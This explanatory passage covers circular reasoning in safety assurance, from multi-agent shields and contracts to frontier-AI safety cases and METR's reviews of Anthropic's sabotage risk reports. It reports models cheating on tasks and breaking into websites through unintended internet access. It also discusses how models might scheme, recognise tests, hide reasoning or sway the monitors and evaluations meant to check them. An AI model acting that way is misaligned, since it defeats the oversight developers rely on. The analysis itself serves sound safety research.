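3. Starting with all the combined states, it removes those in which a monitor is bad. It also removes a state if there is no way to give every agent a non-empty list of permitted actions such that every combination of listed actions leads only to states still in the set.
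4. It repeats the removals until nothing changes.

The contract passes if the starting state is still in the set. Each shield then permits only the actions on its own agent's list. The proof uses the same induction over time as other circular rules. The run starts in the set, and every permitted combination of actions leads to another state in the set, so no monitor ever enters a bad state.

This procedure keeps every state it finds no reason to remove, so it computes a greatest solution, the reading under which K and S were accepted without evidence. This does no harm here because the software tests each state against a model of the environment, not against another agent's certificate. Each state also relies only on states one step later, so an endless chain of reliance corresponds to an endless run in which nothing bad happens, which is all a safety property requires. The same procedure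 would not work for a promise that robot 1 eventually crosses, because two robots that wait forever would pass the check.

A "circular contract" uses circular assumptions to define what each agent must do, but the conditions for passing never use them as premises. The method analyzes all the agents jointly, which is how it avoids the limits that Maier's theorem places on rules that examine components separately. The combined model can therefore be large. With 10,000 environment states and four agents whose monitors have three states each, it can have 810,000 states. The division between agents is useful later, when each shield can work without communicating with the others.

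### What the shields need from timing and from the agents' options

All the agents act at the same time, so their shields must not depend on each other's choices within a step. If robot 1 could go only when robot 2 chose to wait, and vice versa, neither shield could decide first. The check prevents this by fixing each agent's list of allowed actions from the state at the start of the step and testing every combination. At the crossing, it accepts "wait or go" for robot 1 with "wait" for robot 2, but rejects "wait or go" for both. The contract therefore cannot let either robot go, but not both, within a single step. It has to specify which robot may go.

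The lists must also be non-empty. Suppose two robots are moving towards each other too fast to stop. If a list could be empty, "every permitted action is safe" would be true simply because no actions were permitted, and the state would stay in the set even though the robots would collide. The requirement removes this state, and later rounds remove any state from which the robots cannot avoid it. Alur and Henzinger excluded blocking components for a similar reason.

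Each agent must be able to work out its own list from the contract in force and what it has observed. For a real robot with a learned detector, this could bring back the circle between K and S. The proof covers this case only if the model includes the detector's errors at every speed. More generally, the model must include every possible result of an action. Programmers can ensure this for a simulated grid, but it is much harder for a warehouse floor.

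Agents may change contracts during training, but only between episodes, which are separate attempts at the task. Each episode must begin in a state that the new contract's check covers, so that the induction has a base case.

### Searching for contracts

Software also finds the contracts by listing short formulas for each agent, combining them into contracts up to a fixed limit, and keeping those that pass the check. During training, a second program tries the surviving contracts in turn and increasingly favours those that have recently earned the most reward. A poor choice can lower the reward but cannot break the safety rule, because every surviving contract has already passed the check.

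| Task | Contracts tried | Passed | Kept, and stricter than the team's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars following each other | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Routing on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Gathering food together | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Doors and pressure plates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse deliveries | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

In the task with pressure plates, two holders keep doors open by standing on plates while a runner crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields must account for a holder leaving its plate, so they never let the runner enter a doorway. Under the contract, each holder guarantees that it will stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

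The contract for this task would not need a circular rule. A holder can keep its promise by standing still, whatever the runner does, so the runner relies on the holders but they do not need to rely on it. An earlier method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling lets agents rely only on those before them in a fixed order. It could use the same promises if the holders came first.

Adalat and colleagues trained each method three times on each task, for a million steps per run. On the tasks with trains, food and cars, where ordinary separate shields were possible, contracts earned more reward than those shields and came close to a shielded learner with central control. On the other three tasks, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the team's rule directly. The tasks have only two or three learning agents, so they show little about how well the joint check would work for a large fleet.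 The argument for safety relies on the proof, since the experiments measured how much reward the shields preserved.

### Contracts over tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts through tools, for instance by sending an email or issuing a refund. Nobody has a finite model of everything the agent and its surroundings might do, so engineers cannot compute a set of safe states in the same way. They can still check each tool call before it runs.

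*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that uses contracts to supervise language-model agents. The contracts' assumptions and guarantees are formulas about a sequence of tool calls. The formulas use simple tests that need no language model, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit. One example requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call and tells the agent why.

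At each point, a contract has one of three values:

- **Idle:** the assumption has failed for good.
- **Fail:** the guarantee has failed for good, but the assumption has not.
- **Active:** neither has failed for good, although the agent may still owe an action.

ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that were correctly blocked from 32% to 98% on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The agent completed 90% of the permitted tasks, compared with 91% without supervision. A second language model acting as a judge also reached 98% on forbidden tasks, but it let the agent complete only 24% of the permitted ones.

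These results concern single agents, and blocking does not always work so well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents had found other unsafe routes. The review also found that guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

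ContrAgent's format allows mutual assumptions, because it counts the actions of other agents as part of an agent's environment. Suppose a refund agent pays out any order marked "approved", and a records agent marks any refunded order as approved. Their contracts might be:

- The refund agent never refunds an order without a manager's approval, provided that the records agent never marks one as approved without it.
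- The records agent never marks an order as approved without a manager's approval, provided that the refund agent never refunds one without it.

This circle is harmless if ContrAgent supervises both agents while they run. Tool calls happen one at a time, so one agent must break its guarantee first. The other agent has not yet broken its own, so the first agent's contract fails and ContrAgent blocks the call. For this to work, the monitor must see both agents' calls and the manager's real approvals.

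ContrAgent can also score a finished log. Because the contracts are circular, if both agents have broken their guarantees by the end of the log, both assumptions are false. Both contracts then finish as idle, and the final score attributes the failure to the environment instead of either agent. This is the last row of the truth table for K and S. Xiao and colleagues prove that live and final verdicts agree for safety guarantees, but only for logs in which the assumption holds. An analyst could still identify the agent at fault from earlier verdicts in the log.

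ContrAgent tests whether all the contracts in a collection can be satisfied together. The two contracts above pass because both agents could behave well, but passing does not show that they will. ContrAgent also does not check that one agent's guarantee discharges another's assumption, a check that VERDICT makes for functions that call each other. Xiao and colleagues describe their contracts as only a first step towards combining agents, so how to handle mutual assumptions remains open.

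### Proofs attached to each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to supply, with every tool call, a proof that the call cannot break the agreed conditions. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The family does not have to trust the agent, because even a malicious agent cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

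The proof is about a model of the tools, so somebody must also show that the model matches the world. The framework divides this work into modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. For each tool in a module, engineers prove two properties:

- **Coverage:** the model allows for every change the tool can make to the system's records.
- **Fidelity:** if the records described the world correctly before the tool ran, they continue to do so.

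The payment module, for example, records each instruction in the register before sending it, so the register contains every instruction that the payment provider could act on, even if the provider's reply gets lost.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that modules keep these properties when engineers combine them, provided that the modules describe separate parts of the world and pass a compatibility test. When tools run together, each module's part of the world may change only in ways that the module's description allows, even while the module is waiting. For instance, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel only if the payment module's description of waiting includes such charges.

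The theorem does not let one module's guarantee serve as a premise for another's, so it excludes mutual assumptions like those in the warehouse robot's certificates. Suppose a hotel keeps a reservation unless the payment provider has already reversed the payment, and the provider leaves the payment in place unless the hotel has already cancelled the room. Neither module can establish alone that its part of the booking will stay in place. If the engineers combine them into one module, they can prove that the room and the payment both stay in place, because both are in place at the start and neither company can withdraw first.

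Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that interacting parts may have to be treated together, and suggest assume-guarantee contracts as an extension. They develop the framework for one agent under one contract, so multiple agents whose contracts rely on each other would need further theory.

### When gathering evidence needs evidence

A safety check can itself be risky. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) considers agents that manage databases and networks. Before an agent takes a consequential action, such as switching a service to its backup database, a gateway requires recent evidence that the action is safe. One way to confirm that a change can be undone is to freeze the storage and take a snapshot. But freezing a live system's storage is also a consequential action, so the gateway requires evidence for that too.

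He and Yu represent these demands in an Assurance Dependency Graph, which has nodes for actions and for obligations. An arrow runs from each action to the obligations it must meet, and from each obligation to the action that would produce the evidence. In their example of a cycle, checking that a database's copies agree requires a lock on the storage, and the lock requires evidence that the copies agree:

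```
copy check   ---> storage must be locked  ---> storage lock
storage lock ---> copies must agree       ---> copy check
```

The gateway blocks the copy check until the storage is locked, and blocks the lock until the copy check has succeeded, so neither ever starts. Each requirement is reasonable on its own, because copies are easier to compare while nothing is changing, and locking the storage is safer when the copies agree.

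A graph without cycles can still require endless checking if every check needs a further check. He and Yu prevent both problems by ranking actions by risk. Any action that gathers evidence must have strictly lower risk than the action it supports, and actions below a certain risk threshold need no evidence. A cycle would require an action to have lower risk than itself, which is impossible.

The ranking must also have a finite number of levels. Otherwise the risks could keep falling forever, from 1 to ½ to ¼ and beyond, and the agent would never reach a check it could simply carry out. With at most three steps down the ranking and at most four supporting actions for each action, the graph contains at most 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 actions. The falling risk serves the same purpose as the decreasing measure in a proof that a recursive function terminates.

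Ranking the actions does not by itself produce the missing evidence. If the lock ranks above the copy check, the lock may rely on the copy check, but the copy check needs another source of evidence, such as a read-only status report. If no such source exists, the gateway must refuse the action. The ranks also need support. He and Yu suggest confining some checks to a sandbox so that they count as low-risk, but then someone has to show that the sandbox contains them.

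### Deadlock and unsound certificates

The cycle between the two checks looks like the one between K and S but has the opposite effect. The gateway starts with no evidence and permits only actions whose evidence is complete, so it reaches the least solution, in which neither check can start. The warehouse robot's safety case, by contrast, accepted both K and S. A deadlock is a liveness failure because the necessary action never happens, whereas an unsound certificate allows a safety failure.

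A deadlock can still do damage, for example if a hospital's database stays offline because nobody can approve the switch to its backup. People are also tempted to end the deadlock by making the system less safe. An operator might let the copy check run on the assumption that the lock will succeed, and let the lock run on the assumption that the copies agree. The operator would then be accepting two claims that support only each other.

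Both failures can still occur in a graph without cycles. Two checks may each hold a resource that the other needs, even though neither needs the other's evidence. He and Yu's proof that evidence gathering always ends therefore requires further conditions, including time limits on every operation, a limit on retries and a fixed order for acquiring locks. They also warn that evidence can become false while the gateway still treats it as fresh, as can happen when the power is cut just after a check.

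The paper's main results mostly test how well its scheduler handles evidence that expires. In one example, checking how far the backup database lags behind takes 1.2 seconds, and the result is valid for 5 seconds. Confirming that the failed database is isolated takes 6 seconds. If the lag check runs first, its result expires before the isolation check ends, so the scheduler starts the lag check later and both finish together. In 1,200 simulated cases, the method produced 1,075 valid plans and 12 with expired evidence, compared with 647 and 440 for a scheduler that started checks as early as possible. These results are of little use for estimating how often real systems contain circular demands for evidence, or how well a risk ranking would remove them.

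### Copying agents for each round

Teams of language-model agents often work in loops. For example, a writing agent might produce a program and a summary of its tests, then revise the program after a reviewing agent comments on them. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a way to handle such loops in a register of agents for financial institutions.

The register must be an acyclic graph, with arrows from each agent to those that use its output. If an agent fails its test, the register blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, the failure of one that organised trades blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running.

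A loop would make this rule ambiguous. Suppose the writer and the reviewer both pass their own tests, and the register should block each if the other is blocked. Blocking both or neither would satisfy the rule, as with the two solutions of a looped fault tree.

Narayanan and Nagaraj remove the loop by "unrolling" it, which means making a separate copy of each agent for every round, up to a fixed maximum. Two agents and five rounds give ten nodes:

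```
writer 1 ---> reviewer 1 ---> writer 2 ---> reviewer 2 ---> ... ---> reviewer 5
```

The unrolled graph has only one solution. Writer 1 depends on nothing else in the loop, so if both agents pass their tests, the register blocks none of the copies. This is the optimistic answer, but copying the agents does not show that it is right, because the ten nodes still represent only two agents with two test results. If the reviewer was tested only on honest summaries, its result does not show how it will respond to a misleading one.

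To justify the answer, engineers need evidence for the first round that does not come from the loop, such as an independent run of the program's tests. They also need to show that each agent's output is acceptable whenever the output it received was. Showing this once for each agent can cover every round, as the step-by-step certificates do for K and S, but only if it still holds under the conditions of later rounds. By the fifth round, for example, the reviewer may be working from a much longer conversation than any it was tested on.

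Unrolling also works only if the dependence crosses from one round to the next. Suppose the reviewer will not comment until the writer declares the program finished, and the writer will not declare it finished until the reviewer comments. Both conditions apply within the same round, so the writer's and reviewer's copies in each round still form a cycle. If the register recorded only the dependences between rounds, the graph would look acyclic even though the agents were waiting for each other.

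## Circular dependencies in safety cases for frontier AI models

Methods for supervising agents mostly take the underlying model as given, so its developer has to show that the model is safe enough to use. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to publish safety cases and similar reports, which mainly use three kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried; in a control argument, that the safeguards around the model would prevent the harm; and in an alignment argument, that the model would not try. A cycle can form when one kind of argument depends on another, either between a developer and its customers or between a model and the tools that assess it.

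### A developer's case that assumes oversight

In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The argument makes two main claims:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
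- Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities.

The evidence about Gemini's abilities comes from test tasks, while the claim about what scheming requires rests on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. The inability argument therefore assumes that someone is overseeing the model effectively.

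Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers spent about four person-months and found that Google DeepMind had not specified what the oversight involved, or whether "internal deployment" meant use in the laboratory or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also doubted the analogy, because AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than people can realistically review.

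The reviewers offered two counterexamples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could succeed without stealth. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers chose for severe harm. But the examples do show that ordinary oversight, which the inability argument relies on, can fail badly.

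The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. A research paper can reasonably leave out details of oversight that a deployment decision would require.

### Building a robot maker's case on it

A customer might want to reuse the developer's safety case as a module in its own safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), which mainly tests a method for showing that decision-makers understand a safety case. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people.

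The team found that Google DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. Its conclusion covers only use inside Google and rules out only severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp allows at most $10 million in losses, one casualty and no deaths. There are also unresolved objections to the argument, including some that Google DeepMind raised itself.

The first problem comes from the assumption about oversight. Customers who buy the model do not receive Google's controls. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the supposed inability argument was arguably a control argument.

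The published argument is not circular. Google DeepMind's conclusion relies on oversight at Google, and that oversight does not rely on anything at RobotCorp. RobotCorp merely has an assumption that nobody has discharged. A cycle would form if RobotCorp replaced Google's oversight with its own and then justified its own oversight by citing the model's inability. Let M be the claim that the model cannot cause serious harm at RobotCorp, and O the claim that RobotCorp's oversight is adequate:

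```
M: model cannot cause serious harm  ---- relies on --->  O: oversight is adequate
M: model cannot cause serious harm  <--- relies on ----  O: oversight is adequate
```

An engineer could easily make this mistake, because light oversight seems reasonable for a model whose developer has argued it is harmless. M and O would then support each other, as K and S did for the warehouse robot, and both could be false.

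RobotCorp's draft safety case did inherit the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. The team withdrew it because no measurement could show whether it was true. They replaced it with the claim that RobotCorp's code checks detect at least a set proportion of harmful changes planted by testers, without too many false alarms. The checks must work against an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. O therefore no longer relies on the model being weak:

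```
safe use of the agent ---> O: oversight is adequate ---> tests with planted faults
safe use of the agent ---> physical limits on the robots
```

The new graph has no cycle, but it contains very little evidence. The team had no test results for the new controls, and such tests would be convincing only if the planted faults were as hard to find as those a capable model might write. The team therefore changed the decision that the safety case had to support. RobotCorp's managers would now decide whether to pay for further work on the controls, rather than whether to deploy the agent. The draft kept the inability argument as additional support, although the team considered it flawed and intended to remove it.

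The team then looked for other ways O might depend on the agent. If the agent wrote the tests or tools that RobotCorp uses to check its code, the checks would depend on the agent's good conduct. The draft therefore gives no weight to material written by the agent unless a separate check confirms it. RobotCorp must use several checking tools that do not share weaknesses, and any tool the agent helped build does not count.

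The draft's conclusion is valid for three months and applies to a particular version of the model, the software around it and its permissions. After a change to any of these, the agent may propose code but may not add it to the product until engineers have repeated the validation. Repeating the validation is like rechecking the base case of an induction over time after a restart.

### Conditions of use

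Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases that customers can build on. Each would state the conditions under which its claim holds, what the customer has to do, and how the model can fail. It would also give test results in a form customers can use to design their own controls. Suppliers in other industries already provide such documents. The railway standard EN 50129 requires "safety application conditions", and the car industry's ISO 26262 covers parts that a supplier develops without knowing the vehicle they will go into.

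A component case of this kind is a contract between developer and customer. Writing down its conditions would make the arrow from M to O visible, so an engineer who joined the two safety cases could find the cycle. This would not by itself remove the cycle, which depends on what the conditions are. RobotCorp can check whether the agent has permission to change the robots' speed limits without knowing how capable the model is, but it needs evidence about the model's abilities to check whether its oversight is "sufficient for the model's abilities". If the only evidence is a safety case that assumes sufficient oversight, the argument is still circular.

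The developer could break the cycle with an inability argument that assumes no oversight. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very useful to customers but probably won't remain possible for the most capable models. An alignment argument that covered every deployment would also work, but they know of none. Customers therefore have to develop their own control arguments, which the team found difficult even for a hypothetical company. Their trial involved one model and one use, so it shows how the problem arises but not how many real customers have it.

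### A model that debugged its own tests

RobotCorp could exclude tools that the agent had helped to build. Developers of frontier models find this harder, because they increasingly use their models to build and run the tests. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and safety tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it.

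Anthropic nevertheless judged that the risk was not significant, for two reasons:

- Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own.
- It had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Let G be the claim that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals, and R the claim that its evaluation results are reliable. The argument then looks like this:

```
G: no dangerous goals  ---- relies on --->  R: results are reliable
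G: no dangerous goals  <--- relies on ----  R: results are reliable
G: no dangerous goals  ---- relies on --->  experience with training methods
```

The lack of evidence against Opus 4.6 is circular support to the extent that it comes from evaluations the model helped debug. If the model had distorted those results, Anthropic might still have found no evidence. The claim about training methods does not depend on tests of Opus 4.6, so it can support G from outside the cycle. Anthropic's argument is therefore only partly circular, but its strength depends on how well the training methods alone can support G.

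Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 bases that claim on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing coherently misaligned models for research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, mostly agreed with the claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but thought that Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance. It also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, although misalignment could arise in other stages of training. METR withdrew that objection after Anthropic revised its report.

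Anthropic drew some of its evidence about Opus 4.6 from outside testers and trial use rather than from software that the model had debugged. To judge whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had roughly reached the limits set for the automated tests. The survey did not depend on the evaluation software, but it was still weak evidence. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had at first thought such a replacement was already possible or likely within three months. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt.

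The disclosure drew criticism. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), objects that most of the system card consists of Claude models evaluating Claude models with little or no human supervision. Mowshowitz adds that outside testers had only days, but thinks releasing Opus 4.6 would probably have been acceptable after proper testing.

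The essay is right that disclosure does not resolve the circularity. Anthropic would need support for R that does not rely on G. Engineers could, for example, review every change Opus 4.6 made to the evaluation software, or repeat some of the evaluations with software the model had never edited. The review would have to be thorough, because Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

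### Using an older model as the evaluator

Anthropic had relied less directly on the model under test in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), which argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Part of the evidence was an alignment audit, a set of tests for dangerous goals. Claude models ran or graded several of these tests. For each of them, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, either alone or as one of several models whose results it compared.

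Anthropic's trust in these evaluators rested mainly on dozens of hours of human review. It also cited Sonnet 3.7's record of behaving as expected in real use:

```
audit of Opus 4 is reliable  ---> Sonnet 3.7 evaluates honestly
Sonnet 3.7 evaluates honestly ---> human review of its evaluations
Sonnet 3.7 evaluates honestly ---> its record in deployment
```

None of these arrows leads back to Opus 4, so this part of the argument is not circular. It could be extended to later models, with each model evaluating its successor. The extended argument would be an induction over successive model generations, with human review of the first evaluator as the base case.

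Such an induction requires each older model to be honest and also able to recognise dangerous behaviour in a more capable one, which becomes harder as the capability gap grows. In the pilot report, Anthropic relied on progress being gradual and listed changes that would call its conclusions into question for a new model, such as training with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous model. The chance that an evaluator misses a dangerous model also adds up over the generations, as the chance of failure did over the robot's time steps. New human review at each generation would keep the chain short.

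A different part of the pilot report does contain a cycle. Anthropic used Opus 4 for some of its automated monitoring, in which a model checks other models' work for signs of misconduct. It listed monitoring among its evidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. But it trusted Opus 4 to report clear misconduct mainly because of the audit and other evidence about the model's goals:

```
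no dangerous goals      ---> monitoring results
monitoring results      ---> Opus 4 monitors honestly
Opus 4 monitors honestly ---> no dangerous goals
no dangerous goals      ---> audit of Opus 4
```

The audit supports the claim about goals from outside the cycle, so the circularity does not defeat the argument. However, good results from Opus 4's monitoring should not count as a separate reason for confidence, because they are credible only if the audit is right. Anthropic also used two checks that do not depend on Opus 4's good conduct. People audited a small share of the monitored work, and Sonnet 3.7 monitored some code changes.

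### METR's two reviews

METR reviewed the pilot report as well, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, but it was less convinced by some of the supporting claims:

| Claim | Opus 4 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The overall risk is very low | Agreed | Agreed |
| The model is unlikely to have dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | Mostly agreed |
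| The model cannot reliably hide misaligned reasoning or goals | Mostly agreed, for complex tasks | Uncertain |

(The wording of the claims differed between the two reports. For Opus 4.6, the last row concerns hiding misaligned goals from the alignment assessment.)

For the pilot report, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and received unpublished evidence. METR recommended testing the monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had already identified. The right answers in these tests are known in advance, so the results do not depend on trusting the monitors.

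For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a few small tests in which the model monitored another copy of itself. Anthropic found nothing concerning. Opus 4.5, rather than Opus 4.6, graded most of the results. METR was not reassured, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised that the scenarios were artificial. For important reviews, METR recommends using several different language models and having people check their judgements. Different models are less likely to all miss the same problem, although models from one developer may share weaknesses from similar training.

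METR was not fully independent of Anthropic. It relied on Anthropic for much of its information, was able to interview only one employee for the 2025 review, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication of the 2026 review. These limits are reasons to ask whether METR saw everything it needed, but they do not make its evidence circular. The evidence is circular to the extent that METR's conclusions depend on the model under review behaving well, as they partly do wherever METR relied on Anthropic's evaluation results.

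METR's own tests avoid that problem, and their results did not all favour Anthropic. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the two models were not tested in quite the same way. METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a claim in 2025. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out revealing thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

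METR was also more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence does not depend on the evaluation software, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A developer can use such evidence to justify keeping a model in service, but the decision to release it has to rest on trial use and the records of earlier models.

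### When a model may recognise a test

Human review and outside testing do not remove every dependence on the model. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a human grader will see the same good behaviour as an AI grader. Every test of behaviour therefore relies on the claim that the model acts in tests as it would in ordinary use. A developer who defended this claim by arguing that the model has no hidden goals would create another cycle:

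```
no dangerous goals      ---> tests reflect normal use
tests reflect normal use ---> no dangerous goals
```

In the pilot report, Anthropic offered some evidence from outside this cycle. Sonnet 3.7 and earlier models had shown no major changes in behaviour between testing and deployment. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behave well only in tests, a difference should have appeared in deployment. Anthropic considered this weaker evidence about Opus 4 because the observations came from other models.

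METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the problem. Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without any visible reasoning, so reading its reasoning would not show whether it had. METR still accepted the overall conclusion, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had caused no serious trouble. By the review of Opus 4.6, test recognition had become part of METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognised tests and how this changed its behaviour.

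Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers put the chance that a model has dangerous goals at 5% before testing, and that a safe model passes the audit 95% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of dangerous goals to about 0.6% if a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, but only to about 4.2% if it would recognise enough of the tests to pass 80% of the time. In the second scenario, the safety case rests almost entirely on whatever justified the original 5%.

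### The August 2026 risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The assessment includes Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than any Anthropic had released.

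Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examines the argument claim by claim. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to reason and act without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false. This is a common dependence, like the robot's shared battery, not a cycle.

The evidence for the claim may be circular. It comes largely from evaluations in which the models performed poorly at such tasks, but Mowshowitz points out that strong covert capabilities could include the ability to recognise an evaluation. The evaluations would then be reliable only if the models lacked those capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, and finds some reassurance in other evidence that Anthropic presents.

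Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's view that test recognition only partly undermines its alignment assessments, arguing that the effect would be much larger if the model were dangerously misaligned. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a dangerous model passing 80% of the time rather than 10%. How often safe models recognise tests does not show which pass rate is right for a dangerous one.

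Monitoring could provide evidence from ordinary use, but only if it works. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct, because it had already overlooked a large problem in its own evaluations. On 141,006 occasions, a model had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and in three incidents models broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at its competitor OpenAI. The episode shows that a lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, although it does not show that any model had evaded the monitoring on purpose.

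Direct tests of the monitoring would help. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, described a test in which people tried to defeat the monitoring. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that the test covered one key component, not the whole system.

Outside review could also help, but according to Mowshowitz, the trust with authority to request an external review of the August report had not done so. Anthropic did include a review by Claude, which raised a concern that the company's efforts to do well on its own assessments could distort them, and cited particular sections of the report. Readers can check the criticism against those sections whether or not they trust Claude. Claude's approval alone would have been weak evidence, because it would have relied on the good conduct that the report was meant to establish.
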